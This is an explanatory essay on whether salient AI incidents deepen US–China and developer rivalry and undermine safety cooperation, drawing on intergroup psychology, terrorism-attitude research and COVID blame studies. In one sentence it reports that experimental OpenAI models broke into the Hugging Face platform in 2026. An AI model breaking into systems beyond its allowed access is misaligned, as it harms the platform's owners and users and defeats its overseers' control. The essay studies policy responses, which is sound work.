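# Do AI incidents harden rivalry between states and developers, and does that make safety cooperation less likely?

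## The claim and the ideas behind it

After a violent attack, people tend to think worse of the group they hold responsible. Similarly, when an AI system does harm and the public and officials notice, a country or company may become more suspicious of its rivals. If that suspicion also makes the rivals less willing to work together on safety, each accident makes the next one harder to prevent. But a bad enough scare might make rivals more willing to cooperate, by persuading them that they face the same danger.

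A salient AI incident is a harmful or alarming event that involves an AI system and that the public and officials widely notice. The rivals are states, chiefly the United States and China, and developers, the companies and laboratories competing to build advanced AI. Safety cooperation is anything these rivals do together to reduce AI risk, from a simple warning to a mutual pause.

In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, then used AI to write up the result as a report. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent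 need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, says that CNN broke the story in September and that CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

The headline of Campbell (2026), *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, put the blame on the software, but a Chinese reader could easily blame the American military. The Chinese analysts whom Feng interviewed mostly took the episode as a reason to cooperate. Shen Yi of Fudan University said the two countries needed ways to stop technical failures from growing into security crises, although he also mentioned Washington's "strategic anxiety" over China, so even this friendly interpretation included some rivalry. However, a state newspaper chose which views to print, and the boarding they were about never took place. Reactions to an actual boarding might have been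 much more hostile.

### Us and them

Psychologists call the group a person counts as "us" the in-group, and a group that person counts as "them" an out-group. In the mid-twentieth century, a leading explanation of hostility between such groups was that they had real conflicts of interest over land, money or power. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to find the minimum conditions under which people would discriminate between groups. *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016) describes his plan to start with nearly meaningless groups and add features until people began to discriminate, but they discriminated before he added any.

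Tajfel, Billig and colleagues reported the experiments in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). The participants were 14 and 15 years old. Some guessed how many dots they had seen on a screen, and others chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each of them privately which group they belonged to ("overestimators", say, or the Klee group), supposedly based on their answers. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas note in *Minimal Group Effect* that the assignment was random. Nobody met the other members of their group or knew who they were.

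Each participant next worked through a booklet, dividing money between two other people at a time. The participant knew only each person's code number and group, and the choices did not affect the participant's own pay. The options were fixed pairs of sums, which the researchers had designed so that different motives would lead to different choices. In Otten's example, one option awards 12 points to a member of one's own group and 11 to a member of the other group, while another awards 11 and 9. Anyone who wants the most for their own side, or the most for everybody, takes the first option. The second gives one's own side one point less but widens its lead from one point to two.

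Tajfel and colleagues found that the clearest influence on how participants divided money was the size of the gap between the groups, even when widening it meant giving something up. Their own group's profit also had an effect, but the largest joint total had no significant effect. Retellings sometimes leave out fairness, which Otten writes strongly guided the allocations. Otten adds that the wish for a gap outweighed the wish for profit only in some instances. The typical participant compromised between an even split and a lead for their own group.

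Tajfel and his colleague John Turner built social identity theory to explain this. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) defines social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups they belong to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want to think well of their groups, and they judge a group by comparing it with others. That gives them a reason to look for, or create, a difference in their own group's favor. According to Tajfel and Turner, this requires that people identify with their group, that the situation allows a comparison on something they value, and that the other group is worth comparing with. People are most likely to compare their group with similar and nearby ones.

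One objection is that the teenagers did what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner answered that only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis, and that even this minority did not always act on it. They added that a hint about groups could as easily have led people to share, so if it is enough to make them compete, the ease of setting off competition still needs explaining. This reply is fair, but it does not rule out other motives. Some participants may have favored their own group because they expected its members to favor them in return.

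The finding that people favor their in-group has held up well. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study of 20 countries that found this bias in every one, though to differing degrees. They also report that the bias gets stronger when people are reminded of loyalty or competition, or believe the out-group is immoral, and weaker when they are reminded of equality.

None of this shows that people hate the other group. According to Otten, the bias mostly disappears when participants hand out penalties instead of rewards. That finding is less settled than the main one, because the 1971 experiments did find favoritism with penalties, and a later review found that some studies confirm the difference and others do not. Better evidence comes from a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa that Brewer had helped run and revisited in *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999). Almost every group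 rated itself as more trustworthy, friendly and honest than the others, but the correlation between how highly a group thought of itself and how much distance it wanted to keep from outsiders was about zero.

Favoritism can do a lot of damage without hatred. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) argue in *With malice toward none* that it plausibly accounts for more discrimination in the contemporary United States than hostility does. An official who gives the benefit of the doubt only to domestic laboratories is treating foreign ones worse.

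### When the other group looks dangerous

Attachment to one's own group turns into hostility more readily when the other group seems threatening. Brewer cites a South African study in which Black Africans who identified more strongly with their own group also thought worse of Afrikaners, with whom they perceived a conflict. How strongly they identified with their group was not linked to their attitudes toward English-speaking whites.

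Intergroup threat theory is an attempt to explain how this works. An intergroup threat is the belief that another group endangers one's own group's safety, resources or values. *Intergroup Threats* (Stephan and Stephan, 2016) separates realistic threats, which involve tangible harm such as injury, theft or economic loss, from symbolic threats, which concern a group's values and way of life. In both cases, the belief affects attitudes toward the other group whether or not it is accurate. In Germany, for example, people's estimates of the immigrant share of the population predicted their attitudes toward immigrants, but the true share did not.

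Much of the research relies on questionnaires, which makes it hard to tell whether threat causes prejudice or prejudiced people report more threats. In *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory*, Makashvili, Vardanashvili and Javakhishvili (2018) avoided this problem by inventing a people, the "Abirians", so that nobody could have a prior opinion of them. They gave students in the country of Georgia one of three mock newspaper articles. In one, the United Nations planned to settle Abirians in Georgia, where they would compete for jobs and might spread disease. Another described the same plan but emphasized the Abirians' unfamiliar religion and customs. The control article was neutral and did not mention resettlement.

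The researchers then asked 589 students how willing they would be to accept Abirians in various roles. On a five-point scale where higher means more rejection, the average for close roles (a spouse, a boss, a child's teacher) was 2.82 in the control group, 3.39 after the article about jobs and disease, and 3.47 after the one about customs. The average after the jobs and disease article was roughly 0.6 standard deviations (d) above the control group's. The difference between the two kinds of threat was not significant.

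But only the threatening articles said the Abirians were coming, so part of the effect may be a reaction to the prospect of new neighbors of any kind. The threats also explained only about 8% of the variation between students, less than how religious the students were.

Both kinds of threat appear in discussions of AI. A foreign model breaking into a power company's computers is a realistic threat, and an authoritarian government's models spreading its values is a symbolic one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, combined the two in 2024 when he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would bring both new ways of spying on citizens and new cyberweapons. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, criticized this as us-versus-them framing, which describes an issue as a contest between one's own side and a hostile or untrustworthy other side. She also pointed out that it was unclear who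 "us" was, since Altman's "we" seemed to cover both himself and the United States.

### The claim in four premises

With these ideas in hand, the claim that AI incidents harden rivalry and damage cooperation breaks into four premises:

1. The incident raises a sense of threat.
2. People attribute it to a rival group.
3. That attribution hardens the boundary between "us" and "them".
4. The harder boundary makes safety cooperation less likely.

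The argument depends on all four premises being true. If each premise had, for illustration, an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

It is easy to overlook the step of attribution, the judgement of who or what caused an event and whether anyone meant it. Frightened people can blame the software, their own government, or a group that had nothing to do with the event. *News About Terrorism and Attitudes Toward Countries* gives the example of the September 11, 2001 attacks, which worsened an economic crisis and so led Americans to see Mexican immigrants as a threat.

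The premise about boundaries is that incidents harden them, so evidence for it has to show a change. American and Chinese officials distrusted each other's AI plans before any particular incident, so finding distrust afterwards proves little. Their distrust may also have been too high already to increase much.

The psychology suggests that cooperation can fail even without hatred. In Brewer's account, people trust members of their own group more or less automatically, including those they have never met. They don't trust outsiders by default, so any joint project raises the question of whether the other side will cheat. Werner described how this distrust could reinforce itself between states: American companies talk of AI as a race that only one side can win, Chinese leaders hear them and speed up, and this seems to prove the companies right. The argument is about incentives, and the cycle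 it describes can start without an incident.

The opposing hypothesis is that an incident frightens people but the fear need not drive rivals apart. In one of its two versions, the incident leads groups that saw themselves as separate to identify with a larger group, such as all humans. Psychologists have had some success in changing how people draw these group boundaries, but *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment in which new categories did not directly change behavior.

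The other version needs only a shared interest, since two governments that dislike each other can still both want to know when an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory. Thorbecke (2026) makes this kind of case in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, using recent incidents with AI agents to argue that the United States and China should slow their race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. In *Who's watching the machines?*, published in the magazine Beijing Review, Yang (2026) likewise treats the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by experimental OpenAI models as a sign of a gap in AI governance generally.

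Brewer is skeptical that common threats work this way. She argues that a shared danger pulls the members of one group together, but between two groups it mainly draws attention to their distrust of each other. If they already fear or despise each other, the likely result is scapegoating. Stephan and Stephan are a little more hopeful, and allow that under some conditions threats lead to productive attempts to settle a conflict. It is also possible for one hypothesis to hold for some people and the other for different people after the same event.

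### What rivals could cooperate on

A lack of trust matters less for forms of safety cooperation that need little of it. The list below ranks these forms roughly from least to most demanding.

| Form | What each side does | What each side has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Tells the other about a serious AI incident | That the warning is honest, and that the other side will not exploit the admission |
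| Exchange of safety research | Shares test methods and findings about failures | That the findings are sound and will not mainly help the rival build stronger systems |
| Common standards | Adopts the same rules for testing and releasing models | That the other side enforces the rules at home |
| Verified limits | Accepts a cap, for instance on computing power, and lets the other side check | That inspections catch cheating and do not double as spying |
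| Mutual pause | Stops building more capable systems for a time | That nobody carries on in secret or races ahead when the pause ends |

The order is approximate, because good inspections can substitute for trust. A pause that both sides could verify might be easier to accept than a common standard that neither could verify. But the stakes do rise down the table. A false warning wastes a few hours of a government's time, while a government that keeps to a pause as its rival cheats may lose its lead.

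Governments have also begun with incident warnings. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out American export controls on advanced chips, one of the most contentious issues between the two countries. An incident channel of this kind, an agreed line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, requires very little of them. Shen made a similar point about the ship, saying that cooperation need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Hostility could therefore rule out a pause without preventing a warning line, and could even make the line seem more urgent.

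### Attitudes, language and agreements

"Rivalry" can mean what the public feels, what officials say or what governments sign, and one does not always change with the others. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slowing AI development and cooperating with China, but also for keeping the chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). President Trump, meanwhile, was posting that America led China and everyone else. Anyone judging by these statements alone would have expected no cooperation to follow.

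Bessent made his proposal within the week, and Global Times ran its article on the need for cooperation the same day. The summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping then ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But by November 12 the two governments were developing the alert channel and planning to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

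Rivals can also exchange friendly words without reaching any agreement. Public feeling may have little influence on the words or the agreements, since a small number of officials negotiate a warning line and most voters will never hear of it. A poll taken after an incident can therefore be good evidence of perceived threat, blame and hostility, but weak evidence of whether governments will cooperate.

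## What attacks do to attitudes toward other groups

Most research on how a frightening event changes people's opinion of another group is about terrorist attacks. This research is a good test of two of the four premises: that an incident makes people feel more threatened, and that it hardens the boundary between "us" and "them".

There is little doubt that attacks make people feel more threatened. Between 2004 and 2014, a monthly internet survey of British voters included a question about whether the risk of terrorism to British citizens was getting better or worse. In the month before three attacks (the London bombings of July 2005, the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013), about 52% of people answered "worse". In the first few days afterwards, more than 75% did.

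It is harder to tell whether people also turn against a group, and the answer depends a good deal on researchers' methods.

### The average effect

Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes* combines most of the quantitative research from 1985 to 2020 in a meta-analysis, a statistical average over many studies. It covers 1,733 estimates from 326 studies, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. It converts every estimate into a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. A typical manuscript contributed about seven estimates, and the model adjusts for the tendency of estimates from the same manuscript to resemble each other.

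The average correlation between terrorism and hostility toward out-groups was 0.126. It was 0.131 for conservative attitudes, such as support for tougher security laws, and 0.090 for "rallying round the flag", which means growing more attached to the nation and its leaders. All three correlations are small but statistically significant.

Squaring the correlation (r) of 0.126 gives 0.016, so terrorism accounts for about 1.6% of the differences in hostility between people. For equally large groups of exposed and unexposed people, the distance between the groups' averages in standard deviations is d = 2r/√(1 − r²), or about 0.25. If attitudes in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen exposed person would be more hostile than a randomly chosen unexposed person about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. In Godefroidt's illustration, someone who felt neutral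 about illegal immigrants would move from 50 to about 43 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

This effect is less than half the size of the one that the mock articles about the "Abirians" had on Georgian students, probably because most people have already made up their minds about real groups. The smaller figure is therefore likely the better guide to how Americans and Chinese would react to each other.

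The average hides a lot of variation. These are some of the differences that Godefroidt found for out-group hostility:

| What differs between studies | Average r |
|---|---|
| Place | United States 0.164, Israel 0.160, elsewhere 0.084 |
| Attackers | Islamist 0.121, other 0.056 (not significant) |
| Research design | Correlational 0.167, experiments 0.090, before-and-after and long-term studies 0.089 |
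| Time until researchers measured attitudes | None 0.143, at least a day 0.062 |
| Participants | General population 0.151, students 0.057, other convenience samples 0.189 |

The row on research design matters most here. In correlational studies, people who distrusted Muslims all along may worry more about terrorism, even if no attack changed their minds. An anxious or authoritarian personality could also produce both the worry and the distrust. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees a story about an attack, and they find a correlation about half as large. When Godefroidt looked only at the most objective measures of exposure, such as whether people saw a news clip about a particular attack or were interviewed before or after one, the correlation fell to 0.044, which is not significantly different from zero.

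Experiments may understate the effect of attacks, because a news clip in a laboratory is much milder than living through September 2001, and people in the control group know about terrorism too. Still, 0.09 is a better starting point than 0.126 for a single estimate of how far attacks change attitudes.

The research also covers a narrow range of places and attacks. Godefroidt found only seven studies from outside the West, in Nigeria, Colombia, Egypt, Morocco, Pakistan and South Africa. None came from China, so it is risky to assume that the Chinese public would react as Americans do. About 61% of the estimates concern Islamist violence and only 2% concern far-right violence.

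### Interviews before and after an attack

A large survey takes weeks of interviewing. If an attack happens partway through, mostly chance determines who answered before it and who answered after, so a difference between the two groups is probably due to the attack. Social scientists call this a natural experiment.

The sociologist Joscha Legewie used this method to study the October 2002 bombing in Bali, Indonesia, which happened while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in nine countries. *Terrorism and Political Attitudes* (Peri, Rees and Smith, 2021) reports that he found attitudes toward immigrants worsened significantly in three of them: Finland, Poland and Portugal. Unemployment had recently risen a lot in Poland and Portugal, and Legewie suggested that the bombing had drawn attention to an existing source of conflict between groups, though this doesn't explain the change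 in Finland. His results show that, at least in some places, an attack on another continent can worsen opinions of people who had nothing to do with it.

Peri and colleagues studied every fatal attack in Europe that fell within the survey's interviewing periods from 2002 to 2019 and had at least two weeks of interviews on either side. This avoided the risk of choosing famous attacks that researchers already expected to have had an effect, and it gave 16 before-and-after comparisons in nine countries. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's agreement that immigrants make their country a better place to live was 0.16 points higher after an attack, but the change was not significant. The wish to admit fewer immigrants of other ethnic groups rose slightly two weeks after an attack, but the rise did not last.

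Individual attacks had mixed effects. After a jihadist murdered the filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004, Dutch respondents rated the contribution of immigrants 0.4 points lower. French attitudes toward immigrants showed little sign of change after the 2015 shootings at the magazine Charlie Hebdo. Swedish attitudes improved a little after a suicide bombing in Stockholm, and Spanish attitudes toward immigrants hardened after a bombing by Basque separatists, who were not immigrants. With so many attacks and survey questions, a few odd results will look significant by chance.

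These mostly null results count against the premise, but less than they first appear to. The survey's questions were about immigrants in general, not the attackers' own groups. Basque or Irish republican militants carried out several of the attacks, and those attacks gave people no obvious reason to change their opinion of immigrants.

The rally effect is also less reliable than commonly thought. Peri and colleagues found that trust in parliament rose by about 10% in the region of an attack, although the statistical evidence was weak. It rose by 18% across France after the Charlie Hebdo attack. But Nägel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?*, analyzed eight deadly jihadist attacks in five countries separately and found no significant average effect on trust in any institution. In Russia, trust fell. Nägel and colleagues concluded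 that much of the European evidence for rallying came from outliers such as Charlie Hebdo.

The September 11 attacks are an outlier in the American evidence. In Godefroidt's data, the correlation between attacks and rallying behind the government is 0.224 in studies that refer to September 11 and 0.061 in the rest. A government that expects the public to unite behind it after an AI incident is therefore counting on an effect that is usually weak or absent.

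### Repetition and duration

People may get used to attacks, as they do to violence in films. If so, hostility toward other groups should shrink as attacks accumulate, and the public might stop reacting to AI incidents after a long run of them.

To check whether people get used to attacks, researchers extended Godefroidt's dataset to March 2023 and kept only studies of Islamist attacks in Western democracies, which left about 840 estimates. The average effect on political attitudes shrank by about 0.01 standard deviations a year after 2001, but this decline disappeared once the researchers accounted for the studies' location and design and the attacks' death tolls. Location mattered because effects are larger in the United States, where 63% of the studies from before 2005 took place, compared with 22% of the later ones. The number of earlier attacks also made little difference to the effect.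 The average attack moved attitudes by 0.16 standard deviations, though for nearly half of the 15 attacks the researchers examined individually, the effect could have been zero.

The same researchers compared two similar attacks near London Bridge. In June 2017, three men drove a van into pedestrians and then stabbed people, killing eight. In November 2019, one man stabbed two people to death. Both attacks came during election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that matched their views with those of the parties. The researchers could therefore compare many people who used it in the three days before an attack with many who used it in the three days after.

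Opposition to immigration rose by 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations after the first attack and by 0.06 to 0.07 after the second. Support for tougher security rose by roughly twice as much each time. There was little sign that people were getting used to attacks, even though Britain had suffered several others between these two and in the years before. The attacks also made people feel more English, and in 2017 this effect was clearly larger than the effect on feeling British. The researchers suggest that many people see "British" as the more inclusive identity. If so, the 2017 attack strengthened a narrower group identity, which is close to what the third premise predicts, though the shift was at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

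Attacks in Western countries may be too rare for people to get used to them. AI incidents can be much more frequent, and most do far less harm, so this evidence does not rule out the public getting used to them.

How long the effects last depends on what is measured, and strong emotion fades first. *The emotional effect of terrorism* (Bove, Efthyvoulou and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the posts of 324,000 Twitter users around eight attacks in the United Kingdom between 2016 and 2020, counting the emotional words each person used in the three days before and after an attack. In the first 24 hours, words expressing fear rose 21% and words expressing anger rose 14% compared with the day before, and then both returned most of the way to normal. Word counts are a crude measure, since anyone passing on news of a stabbing will use frightening words, but the pattern was much the same in posts that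 did not mention terrorism.

The sense of danger fades more slowly. In the monthly British survey, perceived risk stayed above normal for up to four months after the three attacks, mostly because of the London bombings, which killed 52 people. After the two smaller attacks, answers returned to normal or nearly normal within about a month.

The survey also covered three failed plots against aircraft. In the first week, these raised perceived risk by about 40% less than the deadly attacks did, and in the rest of the first month by only about a quarter as much. Anger rose by less than half as much. The closest AI equivalent is a near miss such as the abandoned boarding of the Chinese ship. If people react to it as they do to a failed plot, it will worry them for a few weeks and make few of them angry.

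Less is known about how long the hostility itself lasts. After both London Bridge attacks, the changes were still visible on election day, up to two weeks later, when the data end. Only 22 of the 326 studies in Godefroidt's review followed attitudes over time. The United States and China took nearly eight weeks to get from Bessent's proposal of an alert system to developing one, so a two-week burst of hostility could have passed before they agreed on anything. But officials could respond during those two weeks with measures such as sanctions, which are easier to impose than to lift. Godefroidt points out that even small and brief changes in opinion can have lasting consequences if politicians respond to them with new policies.

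### Anger, fear and blame

Anger and fear lead people to want different things. Godefroidt reports that researchers link anger at an unjust attack to support for risky retaliation, including military action. Fear goes with caution, which after an attack has meant support for deporting immigrants, ethnic profiling and staying out of foreign affairs. According to Bove and colleagues, people who feel at risk or weak become afraid, while those who feel strong and want revenge become angry. Anger also reduces support for conciliatory policies.

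If the same holds for AI, an angry public would want to punish the rival and would have little patience for compromise. A frightened public would want protection, which could mean a ban on foreign models, a hotline for warnings with the country that makes them, or limits on everyone's most dangerous systems. Fear would therefore leave more room for cooperation than anger, although the support for deportation and profiling shows that fear can lead people to favor equally harsh treatment of the group they fear.

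After an attack people feel both anger and fear, and the evidence conflicts on which is stronger. In the British survey, anger rose most during the first month, but fear rose most on Twitter. The survey asked people to choose words for their feelings about the risk of terrorism, whereas Twitter users were writing about whatever they liked.

Blame has more to do with whom people turn against. Godefroidt sorted the studies by how closely the attackers resembled the group that participants were judging. The correlation with hostility was 0.153 when the link was strong, as between an Islamist organization and Muslims, 0.104 when it was looser, as between Islamist attackers and refugees, and 0.087 when there was none. These differences suggest that people direct more hostility at groups they associate with the attackers, but they do so imprecisely, since more than half of the effect remains when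 there is no link. The Twitter data also fit the idea that blame matters, because posts about immigration became much more negative after Islamist attacks but not after far-right ones.

Some psychologists have proposed another mechanism, in which an attack reminds people that they will die, and they cope by holding on to their own group's values and rejecting anyone who threatens those values. This could help explain hostility toward groups with no link to the attackers. It also implies other reminders of death should have similar effects.

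### Less trust, but no less willingness to negotiate

Most of these studies measure only attitudes. *Through the Looking Glass* (Shoshani and Slone, 2016) also measured whether people still wanted to negotiate with the other side, which is the closest this research comes to the question of cooperation.

The experiment took place in Israel between November 2015 and January 2016, during a wave of stabbings, shootings and car attacks. The participants were 228 students, 118 Jewish Israelis and 110 Arab Israelis. Half of each group watched seven minutes of news footage of attacks by Palestinians on Jewish and Arab victims. The other half watched seven minutes of footage of ordinary crime, including gang killings and stabbings in clubs. Everyone filled in the same questionnaires about the Palestinians of the occupied territories before and after watching.

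The terrorism footage made both the Jewish and the Arab students more anxious and angry, and both groups came to see the Palestinians as more hostile. Trust fell by 0.88 standard deviations among the Jewish students and by 0.53 among the Arab students. Empathy also fell, and stereotypes became stronger. These effects are far larger than the averages in the meta-analysis, probably in part because the researchers measured them immediately after the students watched vivid footage of attacks that were still going on.

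Although trust fell, willingness to negotiate rose by 0.74 standard deviations among the Arab students and hardly changed among the Jewish students.

| Change after the terrorism footage (d) | Jewish students | Arab students |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the Palestinians | −0.88 | −0.53 |
| Empathy | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| Belief that they are hostile | +0.58 | +0.62 |
| Willingness to negotiate | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.74 |

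Shoshani and Slone point out that many Arab Israelis have family, cultural and religious ties to the Palestinians, while also being potential victims of the attacks. They therefore had reasons to want the conflict to end that did not depend on trust. That makes them a poor model for two rival governments, and the Jewish students, who lacked those ties, are a better one. Among the Jewish students, trust fell sharply but the wish to negotiate stayed about the same. A group of 59 is too small to rule out a slight decline in that wish, but a decline as steep as the one in trust would have shown up.

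The experiment is weak evidence about states. The participants were students, they had nothing at stake when they told a researcher they favored negotiations, and nobody knows what they thought a week later. However, Israeli voters outside the laboratory showed a similar combination of attitudes. Peri and colleagues describe a study by Gould and Klor, who found from pre-election polls that terror attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory for peace and also more likely to favor parties of the right. Gould and Klor explained that the parties had changed their positions. Likud, the main party on the right, had gone from claiming sovereignty over the occupied territories to accepting concessions in exchange for peace. A voter could therefore come to favor a party further to the right and still support a compromise.

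This casts doubt on the idea that hostility leads people to refuse cooperation. After an attack, people may dislike and distrust the other side more, and for that reason want an arrangement that prevents another attack. Neither study tested whether they would accept one that relies on the other side's good faith.

The students who watched ordinary crime became somewhat more anxious, but their attitudes toward the Palestinians did not change. Their footage showed deliberate violence and dead victims, but no attacker from the other side. Seeing such violence and being reminded of death were therefore not enough to produce hostility.

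Nearly all the attacks in this research were intentional, had human victims and were committed by someone from a recognizable group. The database Peri and colleagues used includes only intentional acts that aim at a political, economic, religious or social goal and are meant to coerce or send a message to a wider audience. An AI incident can easily lack one or more of these three features. The false report about the Chinese ship killed nobody, and no enemy planned it. If officials in Beijing ordered a Chinese model to attack an American hospital and patients died, the incident would have all three, and the figures for terrorism would be a reasonable guide to the public's reaction. Those figures are probably too high for an accident, unless it is much deadlier than most attacks.

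## How blame decides which group is resented

Most attackers in the research on terrorism belonged to groups the public already saw as outsiders. The few studies of attackers from the majority population found that opinion of minorities improved afterward.

### Attackers from the majority

On July 22, 2011, a white Norwegian who opposed immigration set off a bomb outside government offices in Oslo and then shot people at a Labour Party youth camp, killing 77 people in all. Statistics Norway was partway through its yearly survey of attitudes toward immigrants. According to the agency's *More positive towards immigrants shortly after 22 July*, 73% of those who answered before the attacks agreed that most immigrants make an important contribution to working life, compared with 85% of those who answered afterwards. The share who disagreed that most immigrants are a source of insecurity rose from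 48% to 70%.

Only 17% of the interviews took place after the attacks, and people who answer late in a survey may differ from those who answer early. People can also praise immigrants to an interviewer without treating them any better. A hiring experiment is a harder test because it measures what employers do. Before the attacks, researchers in Oslo sent out job applications under typical Norwegian and Pakistani names, and employers invited significantly fewer of the "Pakistani" applicants to interviews. The researchers repeated the experiment after the attacks and found a very similar gap. Pakistani applicants did not benefit, but the survey answers may still have been sincere, since employers are a small part of the public.

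*Right-wing Terrorism and Out-group Trust* (Solheim, 2018) found evidence against one explanation for the survey result, the "black sheep effect", in which people judge a badly behaved member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. If this effect explained the result, attitudes should have changed most among Norwegians on the right, who would have had the most reason to distance themselves from the attacker. Solheim surveyed the same people more than once and found that trust in out-groups rose most among those who already viewed immigration positively, and less among supporters of the anti-immigration Progress Party.

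Solheim concluded that people were responding to the public reaction to the attacks, which included commemorations across Norway that celebrated openness, democracy and tolerance. The panel is good evidence of who changed but weaker evidence of why, because everyone in the country experienced both the attacks and the reaction.

The best evidence comes from New Zealand, where a far-right Australian murdered 51 Muslims at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. A survey of 47,951 people, already under way at the time, asked them to rate their warmth toward Muslims from 1 to 7. *Hate Begets Warmth?*, by Shanaah, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, estimated that the average rose from 4.06 just before the attack to 4.48 just after it. This rise in warmth was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, about as large as the average rise in hostility after terrorism. Warmth toward other groups, such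 as immigrants and refugees, did not change significantly. The researchers repeated the analysis with false dates for the attack and found no jump, so the attack very probably caused the change.

Shanaah and colleagues report that conservatives soon returned to their earlier level, while liberals stayed warmer for at least 90 days. Their averages cover the first 7, 30 and 90 days, so each period includes the shorter ones. Subtracting the shorter periods gives a clearer picture:

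| When people answered | Liberals' warmth | Conservatives' warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before the attack | 4.43 | 3.75 |
| Days 1–7 after it | 5.02 | 4.31 |
| Days 8–30 | 4.88 | 3.68 |
| Days 31–90 | 4.72 | 3.95 |

The conservatives' figures fall and then rise again, probably because so few conservatives answered, only 39 in the first week and 59 in the next three. Their warmth faded, but in the second and third months they still had about a third of their first week's gain, while liberals had about half of theirs. The two groups therefore differed less than the researchers' summary suggests.

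These two cases may not show that people turn against whichever side the attacker comes from, though they are often read that way. In Christchurch the victims were Muslims, so sympathy alone could explain the extra warmth toward them. Norway is a better test of blame because the attacker there targeted his political opponents. In both countries, a left-wing prime minister also called for tolerance, which may have mattered as much as the attacker's identity.

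Blame may also affect how threatened people feel. In 1995, a white American bombed a government building in Oklahoma City. Research cited by Shanaah and colleagues found that Americans did not report feeling at greater personal risk afterwards. The first two premises are therefore not independent, because an incident may feel less threatening when whoever caused it is one of "us".

### Harm that nobody clearly intended

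People can blame someone for harm that was not deliberate. *Social and Cognitive Psychology Theories in Understanding COVID-19* (Bouguettaya, Walsh and Team, 2022) defines blame as attributing causality, responsibility, intent or foresight to someone or something for a wrong. By this definition, people can blame a laboratory for an accident it should have foreseen. *Framing the Origins of COVID-19* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2020) reviews earlier research and concludes that people tend to assign blame when harm looks intended and foreseeable. People are also more likely to feel angry and want retribution when there is one identifiable target.

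The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful case because it caused enormous harm, began in a rival state, and was not clearly intentional. *When blame avoidance backfires* (Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the name of the disease could redirect blame. In June 2020, 1,439 US residents read a short description of the pandemic that called it either "COVID-19" or the "Chinese virus", a term President Trump was using often. The description also gave either the percentage of people seeking a test who got one or the percentage who did not. Each participant was randomly assigned one of the four versions, so the findings support causal conclusions.

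In an article for the political science site Good Authority, two of the researchers reported that 47% of those who read "Chinese virus" picked Chinese Americans when asked to choose the ethnic group most responsible for the pandemic, compared with 39% of those who read "COVID-19". The label had no effect on how much people blamed China's government. When people described in their own words who had responded badly, those who had read "Chinese virus" were more likely to criticize Trump, and conservatives accounted for most of this effect.

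The label therefore did not shift blame to the foreign government, and some of the blame fell on people who had nothing to do with the outbreak. The second result is less certain than it looks, because in their free answers, people who read "Chinese virus" did not mention Chinese people more often than the others did. The eight-point difference may depend on a question that asked them to choose an ethnic group.

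Similar experiments have had mixed results. In *The real-world effects of calling the COVID-19 virus the “Chinese virus”*, Grabmeier describes an Ohio State University experiment in which the label increased blame of China. According to an article in The Conversation, the difference was 8.5%, and people's existing attitudes mattered more than the label. But in an experiment with 1,200 Americans in March 2020, the label did not significantly change how many saw Chinese immigrants as a danger to public health. In a May 2020 experiment, reminding Americans that the virus came from China changed neither their attitudes toward Chinese Americans nor their support for a harder foreign policy toward China.

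By May 2020 nearly everyone in America, including people in the control groups, had heard where the virus came from, so these experiments may understate the effect of first learning whom to blame. Lu, Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Attitudes toward Asians throughout the COVID-19 Pandemic*, did find an effect in nationally representative experiments. They reminded some participants, chosen at random, of the pandemic, then asked all of them whether they would be willing to live or work with someone from East or South Asia. The reminder worsened social attitudes toward both groups. The pandemic did not start in South Asia, so this is another sign that people are imprecise about whom they blame.

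A pair of experiments in Australia and the United States suggests that people extend blame from a government to groups they believe it influences. Information about the Chinese government's early handling of COVID-19 did not change attitudes toward people of Chinese descent living abroad. A message that the government had influence over Chinese communities overseas made those attitudes significantly worse. If the same is true of companies, Americans will hold a Chinese laboratory's accident against China mainly when they believe the government controls the laboratory.

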